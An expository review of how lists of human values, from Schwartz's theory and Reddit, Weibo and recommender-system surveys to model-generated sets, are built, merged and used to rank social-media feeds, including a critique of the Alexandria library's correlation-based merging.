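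People disagree partly about what counts as anti-democratic. Refusing to accept a lost election does on almost any view. Opposing cooperation with the other party is less clearly anti-democratic, since a voter may think that party's programme is unjust and prefer to defeat it at the next election. The scale gives the two equal weight. A scale limited to violence and the rejection of election results would be easier to defend in public, but both were rare among the posts that Jia and colleagues labelled, so ranking by it would hardly change a feed.

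Warmer feelings toward the other party may also not protect democracy. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation*, a review of the research, describes the evidence as mixed. Dislike of the other party sometimes correlates weakly with anti-democratic attitudes, but laboratory studies that change the dislike find no direct effect on those attitudes. In the feed experiments, Jia and colleagues likewise reduced animosity without changing support for undemocratic practices, and Stray and colleagues reduced polarization without changing support for partisan violence. The public justification for reducing animosity therefore has to rest mainly on animosity being bad in itself.

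A score based on a single value also ignores that value's conflicts with others. Jia and colleagues concede that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is part of politics. They propose balancing several values, which brings their approach somewhat closer to the longer lists of values. Bernstein and colleagues give an example from Facebook, where an attempt to promote conversation between friends also increased the spread of misinformation.

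The reply to these objections is that a narrow value can be tested on people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed that users can often recognise a feed ranked by Schwartz's values, but this doesn't show how months of reading such a feed would affect them. Piccardi and colleagues named an outcome in advance and measured it. Doing the same for a long list of values would be expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that recruiting and paying participants costs about $50,000 per ranker. At that price, testing Schwartz's 19 values one at a time would cost $950,000, and testing every pair would cost another $8.55 million.

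Tests can also reveal conflicts that the score leaves out. The anti-polarization rankers had no term for users' enjoyment, but users reported worse experiences in surveys. Tests can reveal only the outcomes that somebody thinks to measure. An experiment that records warmth, anger and minutes per day will not show whether the complaint about the poisoned water reaches fewer people who could act on it.

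## Value lists drawn from platforms and their users

The rankers in the political experiments served aims that researchers had brought from outside the platforms. Other researchers build their list of values from the platform itself, by asking its users or designers what matters there or by reading what people write. They think a list of values should come from the setting where a system will use it. Liscio and colleagues make a similar case for any software that acts on people's values.

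Applying a general list gives some evidence for this view. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) used a model to estimate how strongly subreddits, communities on the discussion site Reddit, express Schwartz's values. Communities devoted to debate or emotional stories expressed the values strongly, while some photo-sharing communities, such as r/astrophotography, expressed them weakly. Members of r/astrophotography may have firm views about sharp images, honest captions and useful criticism, but Schwartz's list has no entry for any of these.

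### Three lists and how researchers made them

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* has 21 authors, including academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They started from four earlier compilations: a survey of AI ethics policies, a BBC study of its users, a set of well-being measures and a process for ethical system design. They then added virtues from a book on the philosophy of technology, the feminist ethic of care, African traditions that emphasise the bonds between people, and a few known problems such as polarization.

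The team then consulted about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of companies, media organisations, universities and civil society groups. Each member chose a type of recommender, such as social media or news, and rated how important every value was for it. The members discussed the values in small groups at a workshop, and the team revised the list, so the members mostly edited an existing list. Unlike psychologists' inventories, the final list of about 30 values gives an example of how to measure each value and a design change that might promote it.

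For *Making Online Communities ‘Better’*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2024) used an open-ended survey to ask 212 members of 627 subreddits what they valued in their communities. The researchers sorted the 1,481 answers repeatedly until they had 29 subcategories in nine broad categories. They grouped answers by subject, regardless of the respondent's position, so wanting a bigger community and wanting a smaller one both count under "size".

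Ge and Gretzel (2018), in *A taxonomy of value co-creation on Weibo*, developed their categories by reading 570 Weibo posts by tourism marketing organisations and 3,137 responses, rather than by questioning people. They then applied the categories to another 100 posts and 823 responses. "Value co-creation" is a marketing research term for the ways a firm and its customers produce something worthwhile together. It has little to do with the guiding principles that Schwartz studied.

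| | Recommender list | Reddit list | Weibo list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Earlier lists, revised with about 40 experts | Survey of 212 Reddit users | Posts by three tourism bodies and the responses |
| Entries | About 30 | 29 | 28 |
| What a "value" is | Something people consider important in life | Something members care about in their community | Something a firm and its customers create together |
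| Examples | Control, privacy, well-being, accuracy | Content quality, trust, size, spam | Adding humour, asking for a better deal |

### What users do with the new entries

Humour, factual accuracy, content quality and freedom from spam matter to almost anyone who reads a feed, but the lists of Schwartz, Maslow and Hofstede have no separate entries for them. Kolluri and colleagues therefore included all three platform lists in Alexandria, and their experiment shows how people used each list on its own.

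The 32 participants who had only the Reddit list largely agreed with one another. Their average weights differed clearly from zero for seven of the eight entries. They gave positive weights to content quality (0.68) and knowledgeable people (0.65), and negative weights to spam (-0.70) and offensive content (-0.55). With the recommender list, the average weights differed clearly from zero for seven of 13 entries.

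Kolluri and colleagues report no such entries for the Weibo list, which is almost certainly a mistake. In their appendix, "Adding humor" has an average weight of 0.72 among people who had only that list, with a margin of 0.17, and "Adding factual information" has 0.67, with a margin of 0.19. Both weights are far from zero however one reads the margins. Humour was among the most popular entries on any list.

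The agreement about quality and spam is weaker evidence of shared preferences than it seems, because "quality" already means that something is good, and people don't call a post spam if they are glad to see it. Two people can both set content quality to 1 while one wants careful analysis and the other wants well-lit photographs. If nearly everyone wants less spam, a platform can reduce it for everyone, so a slider adds little. Sliders are more useful for values that people weight differently, such as tradition.

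Accuracy is probably the value that critics of social media most often ask for, but a model that sees only a post's text, images and links can't tell whether a new claim is true. Kolluri and colleagues cite accuracy as an example of a value they dropped because it requires outside fact-checking, yet their final library includes it, defined as ensuring that information is correct and reliable. In practice, the label probably reflects whether a post sounds careful, so a fabricated story with a confident tone and an invented source could score well.

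### Definitions written for replies and survey answers

A value list drawn from social media may not describe posts. The Reddit categories describe what people said in a survey, and the Weibo categories mostly describe how people reply to a company. Alexandria's definitions still reflect these origins.

"Spam, Reposts, Bots" is defined as "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content". This reasonably describes a survey answer that complains about spam, but in a feed, a post saying "this place is full of bots" would score 2 and a bot's post would score 0. A user who lowered the value to get rid of spam would therefore see fewer complaints about it but the same amount of spam. "Offensive, Abusive, Harassing Content or Behaviors" has the same fault. Its definition refers to "addressing" such behaviour, so a moderator's reminder to be polite fits it better than an insult does.

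The value "Adding humor" means using humour "in non-humorous contexts". That definition fits a joke in reply to a hotel's announcement, but a stand-up routine is already a humorous context. A model that followed the definition closely would give the routine a 0, even though Kolluri and colleagues match the value to an interviewee who likes stand-up comedy.

The model probably relies on the names much of the time, as it may with Hofstede's badly defined dimensions, and in those cases a bot still gets a 2. As with Hofstede's dimensions, the remedy is to rewrite each definition so that it describes a post. For spam, "The post is repetitive, unsolicited or automated promotion" would do. This definition departs from what Weld and colleagues found, since their category covers everything people say about spam, including the view that a subreddit has too many rules against reposts.

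The recommender list also loses its focus when it is limited to values that a single post can show, because this removes much of what the experts considered important and keeps some of what they didn't. Many of the entries, such as privacy, control and accountability, are duties of a platform and would be removed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* also mentions broader social values, including civic engagement, environmental sustainability, and tradition and history, which did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms in its survey and literature review. These would be kept because posts can easily express them, and all three are in Alexandria.

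### Whose view each list records

The experts who shaped the recommender list understood how such systems work, and several worked for companies that run them. This may help explain why the list includes usefulness to the platform's operator as well as to users. The team describes its values as ones that people have found relevant to recommenders, and doesn't claim they are universal. It deliberately included members from industry, academia and civil society.

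The Reddit list records the views of people willing to fill in a survey. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* criticises surveys of this kind for their limited size and selection bias, and instead measures what communities write. The bias may matter most for people whom a community treats badly, because they may have left before a survey is run. Weld and colleagues themselves call for more attention to the values of vulnerable members.

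Upvotes offer a partial check on the Reddit survey. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) used a language model to extract values from highly upvoted Reddit comments, without starting from a fixed list. These values match 11 of the survey's 29 subcategories and 14 of the 21 kinds of behaviour that moderators in another study wanted to encourage. The researchers think only 18 of the 29 subcategories could be detected in a comment's text, and they attribute the seven misses among those 18 to information the model lacked, such as each community's rules. Two very different methods therefore agree on a core set of values, though people who never vote have no influence on the second method either.

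Kolluri and colleagues judged that only nine of the same 29 subcategories are suitable for labelling single posts. One team rejected at least half of the subcategories that the other considered detectable, so judgements about what a text can express depend on who makes them.

The Weibo list has the narrowest base. Ge and Gretzel acknowledge that they studied one platform and three organisations, and they recommend repeating the work with other kinds of firm. People who write to a tourist board ask for discounts and tag friends they would like to travel with. They have less reason to argue about justice or console the bereaved, so a list made from their replies has no obvious place for either. (Alexandria credits the Weibo study with entries such as "Transparency and explainability", but that value appears under the same name in the recommender list and almost certainly comes from there.)

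### Lists with no fixed length

Any fixed list of values leaves something out. Language models have made it practical to work without one, and several projects use a model to list whatever values seem relevant to each case.

The largest such list is ValuePrism, which Sorensen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Value Kaleidoscope*. They started with 31,000 short situations that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi, an AI system that gives moral judgements. GPT-4 then listed the values, rights and duties at stake in each situation. In a case of lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty counts against the lie and friendship counts in favour. This produced 218,000 entries, about seven per situation. The number of different values is much smaller, because a value such as honesty has a separate entry for each situation in which it appears.

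Human annotators judged 91% of the entries to be high quality. Sorensen and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to propose values for new situations, rate how relevant each one is, and judge whether it supports or opposes the action. People preferred Kaleido's sets of values to GPT-4's for accuracy and coverage.

Kaleido's two ratings could distinguish a post that attacks tradition from one that ignores it, which the single label used by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues can't do. But ValuePrism concerns actions that somebody might take, and many posts don't describe any. Its evaluation is also limited, because an annotator can easily reject a value that doesn't belong but is less likely to notice one that GPT-4 never mentions. Sorensen and colleagues surveyed annotators from many backgrounds about whose values the dataset represents.

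Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, let people supply the values and use the model as an interviewer. Their method has several steps:

1. A participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice about an abortion.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it answers, and looks for the value behind any slogan or rule.
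3. The model writes a value card with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant corrects it.
4. The system merges cards that describe the same value.
5. Participants read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser.
6. If enough participants agree, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

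The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% considered the final graph fair, even if others hadn't voted for their value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often ranked highest in the graph without anyone naming those people as experts.

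These are good results for a method that people on both sides of a divisive question have to accept, but they concern only the process. The paper doesn't train a model on the graph, so it can't show whether people would also approve of the resulting answers. A model also conducts the interviews and drafts the cards, and a participant who finds a card well written may accept a value she would have put differently.

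A designer using a moral graph for a feed would need questions about feeds, such as what to show someone who has just lost a job. One participant's card might list practical openings as something to look for, and another's might list honest accounts from people who have been through the same thing. These cards are far more specific than "caring", and a model could check a post against them. But they would apply only to that situation, so a platform would need many interviews to cover an ordinary day's posts.

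For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) started with about 700,000 conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in February 2025. They removed those that called for purely factual answers, which left about 308,000. They then used a language model to identify the values that Claude expressed in each conversation and any that the user stated. The researchers grouped similar values into a hierarchy of 3,307 values under five headings: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the model's judgements in a sample.

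Many of the values are specific to a context. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" when people asked about relationships and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events, which supports the view that the setting determines which values matter. But these are the values of an AI assistant at work, and the most frequent include helpfulness and professionalism, so the list would be a poor fit for a feed full of jokes and family photographs.

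A designer could apply the same method to posts, but the list would show which values are common on the platform rather than which ones users want more of. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that hedonism and stimulation are the strongest values in X's feeds, so a list based on frequency would start with those. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* partly avoids this problem by using only comments that other users had voted for.

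### Feeds that users steer in their own words

Users could also write their own lists of values, rather than have a model write one for each situation. El Malki and colleagues (2026) built Bonsai, a system that makes feeds from a user's description in ordinary language. Bonsai turns the description into a plan, finds sources, filters their posts and ranks what remains. The user can see and change each stage. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried it over several weeks. They found new content and got rid of irrelevant or hostile posts, but this took more effort than they were used to.

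In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can write such instructions. They asked 37 people who don't program to create personal content filters in three ways: by labelling examples, by writing rules, and by describing to a language model what they wanted to remove. The descriptions worked best. Participants struggled to improve their filters afterwards, whichever method they used, because it's hard to know which words in an instruction caused a mistake.

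A written request can express conditions that sliders can't, such as showing caring posts only when they're about politics. It also lets the user describe what she wants in her own words.

However, a user who describes her values in free text has to know what she wants. Many of the people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed had no values in mind before they saw the list. One came across "obedient", thought of videos that celebrate submissive wives, and realised that she wanted to avoid them. She might never have typed that into an empty box. A list can suggest values as well as record choices, which favours giving users a list to start from and free text to correct it.

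Free text also intensifies an old conflict between user control and well-being. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* raises the question of what a system should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. If that person writes "more dieting videos", the instruction is clear, and a system that simply follows instructions has no value to weigh against it. A system with well-being on its list can at least record the conflict.

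### Where a value ends and a topic begins

People who ask for values in their own words seldom separate them from topics. When Kolluri and colleagues asked participants which values were missing, one person who had a single list wanted to see "progressive values, human rights values, art and literature values". Art and literature are topics that people can write about from any moral outlook.

The platform lists also mix abstract values with content-oriented entries. Kolluri and colleagues say that Alexandria accepts both freedom and humour, for example, provided that each entry has a definition a model can apply. They warn that if designers draw no boundary, an entry in the library may end up no different from a filter for sports or pop culture.

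One way to distinguish a value label from a topic label is to ask whether two posts on the same subject could get different labels. A post that welcomes a new coal mine and one that condemns it for poisoning a river are both about the environment, but only the second expresses concern for it. If a model gives both a 2 for "Environmental sustainability", it is labelling a topic. Posts that take opposite sides can still express the same value. If one supports a wind farm to protect the climate and another opposes it to protect a valley's birds, both should get a high label because both show a desire to protect nature.

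The reverse check is whether an entry appears across unrelated subjects. Honesty passes because it appears in posts about marriage, science and used cars. Humour also passes, although it is closer to a style than to a goal in life. "Asking for clarification" passes too, but it is something people do in conversation. People don't cite it to justify a career or a vote, so it isn't a value in Steinert's sense.

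General value lists have the same problem. In the experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, participants recognised feeds ranked by preservation of nature more often than feeds ranked by self-directed actions, though few trials involved nature. Posts about nature have distinctive words and photographs, but a post on any subject can show someone acting independently. If designers keep the values that models and users recognise most easily, their lists will increasingly favour values tied to particular topics, whatever theory they started from.

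Kolluri and colleagues defend the mixture on practical grounds. A user who wants news of social change in a light-hearted feed can raise "Progress" together with "Adding humor" and "Cheerful" without needing to decide which of them are values in the philosophical sense. This defence works well for a tool that people install for themselves. It works less well if a platform sets the weights and tells the public that its feed reflects human values, because that claim depends on what the entries measure.

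### Whether a model can recognise local values

If values differ between settings, a model has to learn the local ones. The easiest way to teach it is to describe the community in the prompt. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VASTU* on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits on gaming, science, advice, politics and general questions.

They used votes to measure what each community values. A comment counted as valued if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit, and as not valued if it was in the bottom 70%. They left out the comments in between and took equal numbers from both groups. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen non-valued one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

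| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rating comments by how free they are of toxicity | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o with a basic prompt | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o told to consider Schwartz's values | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o with the community and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma, a small model trained on the task | 0.65 |
| Gemma with the community and the preceding comment | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier trained on all 15 communities together | 0.73 |
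| ModernBERT trained on each community separately | 0.74 |

Rating comments by their lack of toxicity did worse than guessing, so politeness is a poor substitute for local values. Prompted models also missed inside references, casual humour and personal experience. The Weibo list has entries for humour and personal experience, which counts in its favour, although its tourist replies seem very different from comments on a gaming forum. Telling GPT-4o to analyse comments with Schwartz's values helped only slightly.

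Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on examples from a community to recognise its values, and that better prompts won't be enough. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting. The basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were. A model that took the question literally would answer "no" nearly every time, which may explain much of why prompted models missed over 80% of valued comments. The prompted models also answered only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave a graded score, which usually helps on this measure. Gemma also answered yes or no, so its advantage over GPT-4o, 0.71 to 0.62 with the same context, is the fairer evidence for training.

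The study also used comments from 2016 and 2017, and the models it prompted (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) are well behind current ones. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5-mini, the reasoning model, did worst of the three with the basic prompt.

The last two rows of the table give the most direct evidence on whether values are local. Training a separate classifier for each community raised the result by only 0.01, much less than the variation between communities. Most of what earns votes may therefore be the same everywhere. But each separate classifier learned from about 4,000 comments, while the joint one learned from about 60,000. Doing equally well with a fifteenth of the data suggests that local examples are more useful for training.

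Votes are an imperfect guide to a community's values. An early comment in a busy thread collects more votes than an equally good one posted a day later, so even a perfect judge of those values couldn't reach a score of 1. Members may also vote for a joke they enjoy while wishing the community joked less.

### Conflicts that the lists leave out

Two of the teams behind the three fixed lists mention particular conflicts between values, though none of the lists arranges its values in a circle as Schwartz does. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes tension between free expression and safety, and between privacy and usefulness, as when a platform could help someone by guessing that they are ill. Weld and colleagues describe a conflict when many new members join a community, which may want both to grow and to keep its standards.

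These conflicts are more relevant to running a platform than the one between tradition and stimulation. But a list of 30 values has 435 pairs, and a designer can't work out from these conflicts which of the other pairs conflict. Most of these conflicts are also between aims of the whole service. A designer who keeps only the values that a post can express will drop privacy, which also removes the conflict between privacy and usefulness.

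Someone who prefers platform lists can reply that the ranking formula ignores Schwartz's conflicts anyway, so leaving them out doesn't change how the system sorts posts. A designer can also look for conflicts in the data, for example by checking which values users raise and lower together. That would reveal conflicts between what people want to read, which may differ from conflicts between ways of living. The moral graph goes further than the other methods here because it records relationships between values that participants have judged themselves. Each arrow means that one value is wiser than another in a given situation. It could settle a conflict in that situation, but it doesn't show that the two values would conflict anywhere else.

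## Building one library out of several frameworks

The platform lists include humour and spam but not salvation or mature love, and the psychologists' lists do the reverse. Kolluri and colleagues conclude from such gaps that a feed needs several lists. They also point out that earlier rankers each optimised for one value that researchers had picked, while a feed has to balance many. In their view, no single set of values suits every community or platform.

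Jahanbakhsh and colleagues consider Schwartz's values broad enough on their own, and the coverage figures support them. In their data, 5.6% of posts express none of Schwartz's 19 values, compared with fewer than 3% of the posts Kolluri and colleagues labelled using the 78 values in Alexandria. The posts, models and scales differ, but having four times as many values evidently adds little coverage. The argument for a large library therefore has to be that it distinguishes more finely between posts.

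Kolluri and colleagues chose six well-known source lists to demonstrate a procedure that could take in any other list, and they don't claim that these six are the best available. Three are general (Rokeach's survey, Maslow's needs and Hofstede's dimensions) and three concern online platforms. They cite Schwartz and moral foundations theory but include neither list, and they don't explain why. Rokeach's survey includes many of the same values as Schwartz's list, but some participants asked for values related to material wealth, which the team couldn't match to anything in the library even though Schwartz's list has an entry for it.

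### Three filters and a merge

Two members of the team read every value with its original definition and independently applied three filters. They kept a value if it concerned the content of a post, if a reader could identify it in a single post, and if its label wouldn't depend mainly on the reader's taste. After settling their differences, they lightly edited the definitions of the remaining values and had GPT-4o-mini label posts from 0 to 2. They then merged values whose labels tended to occur together.

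| Source | In the source | After the filters | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender list | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Rokeach | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Hofstede | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Reddit list | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| Weibo list | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 146 | 111 | 78 |

(The paper's text gives 145 source values, but the column adds up to 146.)

The individual rows are less reliable than the final total. Hofstede's row includes four values from Rokeach's survey, and Rokeach's row shrinks by exactly four at the filters, so those values may have been moved to Hofstede's row rather than filtered out. The Weibo row probably includes several entries from the recommender list, such as "Progress", "Labor" and "Mental health", which hardly describe replies to a tourist board. If so, the merge kept fewer of the Weibo list's 24 entries than the 23 shown, and more of the recommender list's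 24 than the 10 shown.

The first two filters follow from the scoring formula, which scores each post separately and so can't represent a property of the whole feed. They removed "Size of Community" and the entries on user control and varied content. Alexandria's sliders still give users some control, but variety is lost. The library's "Diversity" entry is defined as appreciation and respect for cultural differences, so a user who raises it hoping for a varied feed could get twenty posts on one subject. A ranker could produce variety by lowering a post's score when similar posts already rank above it. Kolluri and colleagues leave such feed-level values to future work, noting that encoding them would require access to all the posts the platform is considering.

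The third filter is harder to apply consistently. The team removed "Personal Preferences" but kept "Usefulness", defined as "Providing relevant and helpful services or information". A post about replacing a bicycle chain is relevant to cyclists but few others, so the model has to assess its usefulness to a typical reader. The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers disagreed.

The labelling prompt also contains two instructions for doubtful cases, and the model could follow either. One is to answer 0 if a post doesn't reflect a value "or it is unclear". The other, at the end of the prompt, is to give a best guess if the model doesn't know. The model also rates all the requested values in one answer, so the label for one value may depend on which others are in the prompt.

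### What a correlation of 0.6 means

To find overlapping values, Kolluri and colleagues collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' "For You" feeds. The model labelled the posts for all 111 values, and the team sampled 100 posts for each value. They then compared all 6,105 pairs of values and merged any pair with a correlation of 0.6 or above.

If a label records only whether a value is present, the correlation between values A and B is

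r = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of posts that express each value, and p_AB is the share that expresses both. If each value appears in 10% of posts, the correlation reaches 0.6 when 6.4% of posts express both. The rule then removes one of the two values, even though 36% of the posts that express one don't express the other.

The rule can also miss cases where one value always appears with another. Suppose a broad value appears in 20% of posts and a narrow one in 5%, and every post with the narrow value also has the broad one. The correlation is only 0.46, so the rule keeps both. Keeping both may suit users who want to choose between a general slider and a specific one, but it leaves many similar entries in the final library, including "Knowledge, informativeness", "Adding factual information", "Education and Entertainment", "Cognitive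 needs", "Knowledgeable People" and "Wisdom".

The sampling also affects r, because r depends on how common the values are. Taking 100 posts for each value makes rare values more common in the sample than in a feed, so a pair could reach 0.6 in the sample but fall below it in an ordinary feed.

Kolluri and colleagues chose 0.6 because it is the upper end of "moderate" in a guide to correlation. That convention wasn't designed to show how many sliders people can manage or whether they see two values as different. The team acknowledges that the rule may merge values some people consider distinct, but defends this as necessary to keep the library manageable. They suggest other designers could change the threshold or have people review the merges, but report only the library that 0.6 produced.

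When the program "merges" two values, it actually deletes one and keeps the other's name and definition unchanged. The full library has no entry for "obedient", for example, the value that one interviewee wanted to avoid. The nearest entries are probably "Duty" and "Adherence to Norms", whose definitions concern responsibilities and community rules.

### The order of the list decides what survives

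The merge is greedy, meaning the program goes through the pairs one at a time and never reconsiders a decision. When a pair reaches the threshold, the program keeps the value that comes first in the list.

Three values are enough to show the effect. Kolluri and colleagues report that they dropped "Happiness" because it correlated strongly with "Cheerful". Suppose that correlation was 0.65, that Happiness and Inner Harmony correlated at 0.62, and that Cheerful and Inner Harmony correlated at only 0.35. (These figures are invented.)

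| First in the list | What the program removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Happiness | Cheerful, Inner Harmony |
| Inner Harmony | Happiness | Cheerful, Inner Harmony |
| Happiness | Cheerful, Inner Harmony | Happiness |

If Happiness comes first, a user who wants calm posts but not jokes has only one slider for both. The labels and the threshold are the same in every row.

The example assumes that the program stops comparing a value with others once it deletes it, which the paper doesn't specify. If the program still compared Happiness with Inner Harmony after deleting Happiness, a list in the order Cheerful, Happiness, Inner Harmony would be reduced to Cheerful alone, even though the correlation between Inner Harmony and Cheerful is only 0.35.

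Kolluri and colleagues name only a few of the merged pairs and don't give the order of the list, so it's unclear how many of the 78 values were kept because of that order. They could find out by shuffling the 111 values a thousand times, repeating the merge each time and counting how often each value is kept. People could then decide whether to keep the values for which the result depends on the order.

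Complete-linkage clustering would avoid the problem. It joins the closest pair first and adds another value to the group only if that value reaches the threshold with every member. Here it would group Cheerful with Happiness and leave Inner Harmony separate, whatever the order. A person would still have to name the group, which is reasonable because users need to understand the name.

The order matters more if the library grows. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of values" to which users and communities contribute. If new values are added to the end of the list, the program will delete any that closely resemble an established value, even if the new ones are better defined. The team asks what procedures should govern merging but does not answer the question.

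### One model's view of what overlaps

Two labels can be correlated because they describe the same value, because they describe different values that often appear in the same posts, or because the model makes the same mistake with both.

The program can merge two unrelated values if the model makes the same mistake on both. Suppose honesty and courage each appear in 10% of posts and are unrelated. The model labels most posts correctly, but it also assigns both values to every post that sounds earnest, and these posts are a random fifth of the feed. Each label then appears in 28% of posts, and both appear together in 20.8%. Their correlation rises from 0 to 0.64, and the program deletes one of them. Random mistakes instead lower the correlation between real synonyms, so both stay in the library.

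Another model's labels might therefore have produced a different library. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used language models to judge which of Schwartz's ten values the morals of stories express, and the models differed in how often they assigned values, with Gemini doing so at a substantially higher rate. But whichever model judged, morals written by models received more values than morals written by people. A pattern in the labels can therefore hold across models even when the labels differ. It is unknown whether the correlations behind Alexandria would hold in the same way, because Kolluri and colleagues calculated them from one model's labels.

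One remedy is to combine several models' judgements. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) does this when it matches questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, to Schwartz's ten values. This should reduce the noise from any single model, but not mistakes that all the models share. Human labels would be a better test of the merges, but the raters in the Alexandria study judged each value separately, so their labels can't show whether people see the same overlaps.

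### A taxonomy merged by hand

Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, combined four lists of values by reading and comparing them. They wanted to label the values that arguments appeal to but often don't name. They started from Schwartz's refined theory and compared it with Rokeach's survey, the World Values Survey and the Life Values Inventory, which counsellors use. They checked all four against a sample of arguments and added nine values that Schwartz's theory lacked, including privacy, courage, a comfortable life and being logical.

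The result has four levels:

- 54 values, such as "Be helpful" and "Have good health".
- 20 categories, made up of Schwartz's 19 values and a new one called "Universalism: objectivity".
- Schwartz's four groups, such as conservation and self-transcendence.
- Two broad contrasts, between personal and social focus and between growth and self-protection.

The taxonomy also records every source that lists a value. Equality, for instance, is in all four. Alexandria gives a single source for each value, and the one it gives for equality is wrong.

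Kiesel and colleagues also partially checked whether their list was complete. Crowdworkers labelled 5,270 arguments with the 54 values and could comment on anything missing. They described 48 other values, such as being fair or being modern, and the researchers could place most of them under existing values or combinations of values. The researchers judged these matches themselves, but the suggestions came from people who hadn't built the taxonomy.

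### What the parents are for

Each argument in this dataset automatically receives every parent of the values it is labelled with. For example, one argument supports austerity because it would reduce a country's deficit. Its labels are "having no debts", "a stable society" and "being responsible", so it also receives their parents, "personal security", "societal security" and "dependability", and the higher-level values "conservation" and "self-transcendence".

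A feed could use these levels to show a few sliders first and more detailed ones on request. Schwartz's 19 values have no separate entry for health, but this library lists it under personal security. A user could raise health alone to see more posts about exercise, or raise personal security if they care about safety in general.

Alexandria's 78 entries have no parent categories. To help new users, Kolluri and colleagues convert each entry's name and definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sort the entries into five clusters and show the one closest to the centre of each. These are "A World at Peace", "Education and Entertainment", "Knowledge, Informativeness", "Appreciation" and "Collectivism". The extension then suggests ten more entries similar to the ones the user has chosen. The clusters help users find entries but aren't parent categories, because a weight on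 "Appreciation" doesn't affect the other entries in its cluster.

Parent values also let a designer handle near-synonyms without deleting any. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents software that gives a parent the highest score among its children. If a text scores 0.25 for self-directed thought and 0.5 for self-directed action, it scores 0.5 for self-direction. Three similar values with the same parent therefore can't raise its score more than the highest-scoring one would alone, and the designer can keep all three for users who care about the difference.

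Placing values by hand has its own risks. Kiesel and colleagues put courage under achievement, so a user who raises the weight on achievement would also see more content about, for example, a bystander who stopped an attack. They put objectivity between tolerance and self-directed thought because it seemed to fit there. Schwartz, by contrast, built his circle from people's survey answers. But Kiesel and colleagues published their decisions, so anyone can dispute them, whereas obedience dropped out of Alexandria without anyone deciding to remove it.

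The upper levels are also less informative than they look. Most arguments were labelled with both sides of each broad contrast, so the contrasts hardly distinguish them. Kiesel and colleagues also trained BERT, an early language model, to detect the labels, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. It scored 0.71 on the four groups, lower than the 0.75 from assigning all four to every argument. On the 20 categories it scored 0.34, against 0.28 for assigning them all. Current models would probably do better, but a group that applies to most texts will remain a poor basis for sorting them.

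Parent values can also mislead a classifier. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026), subtitled "When Hard Gating Hurts", examines whether they help identify finer values when labels are sparse or ambiguous. A hard gate picks the parent first and then considers only the values under it, so a wrong first choice rules out the right value.

The hierarchy was possible partly because the four source lists rest on similar ideas of what a value is. Kiesel and colleagues excluded lists made for narrower purposes, such as management or consumer research. Alexandria's sources have much less in common. The library contains both "Salvation" and "Asking for a better deal", and it's hard to think of a parent category for both that would mean anything to a user. A designer who wants humour and spam on the list may have to accept a flat library, or several small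 hierarchies side by side.

Later projects have mostly used the 20 categories rather than the 54 values. In *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel et al., 2023), 39 teams competed to detect the categories in over 9,000 arguments. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) adopted the taxonomy for AI systems that comfort people. In a poster, *Aligning Social Media Feed Rankings with Users’ Values*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues planned to rank posts with the classifier from the 2022 paper, but the published system uses GPT-4o and Schwartz's 19 values. The next competition, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, covered about 3,000 texts in eight languages and also went back to Schwartz's own values, so Kiesel and colleagues' additions evidently weren't essential to either project.

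### Merged lists for other purposes

Kiesel and colleagues describe a "meta-inventory" from 2010, in which Cheng and Fleischmann reduced 12 value lists from different fields to 16 values and found that the lists overlapped a lot. Kiesel and colleagues didn't use it because it makes fewer distinctions than Schwartz's theory. If lists from different fields overlap this much, a seventh or eighth general list adds fewer new values to a library than its length suggests.

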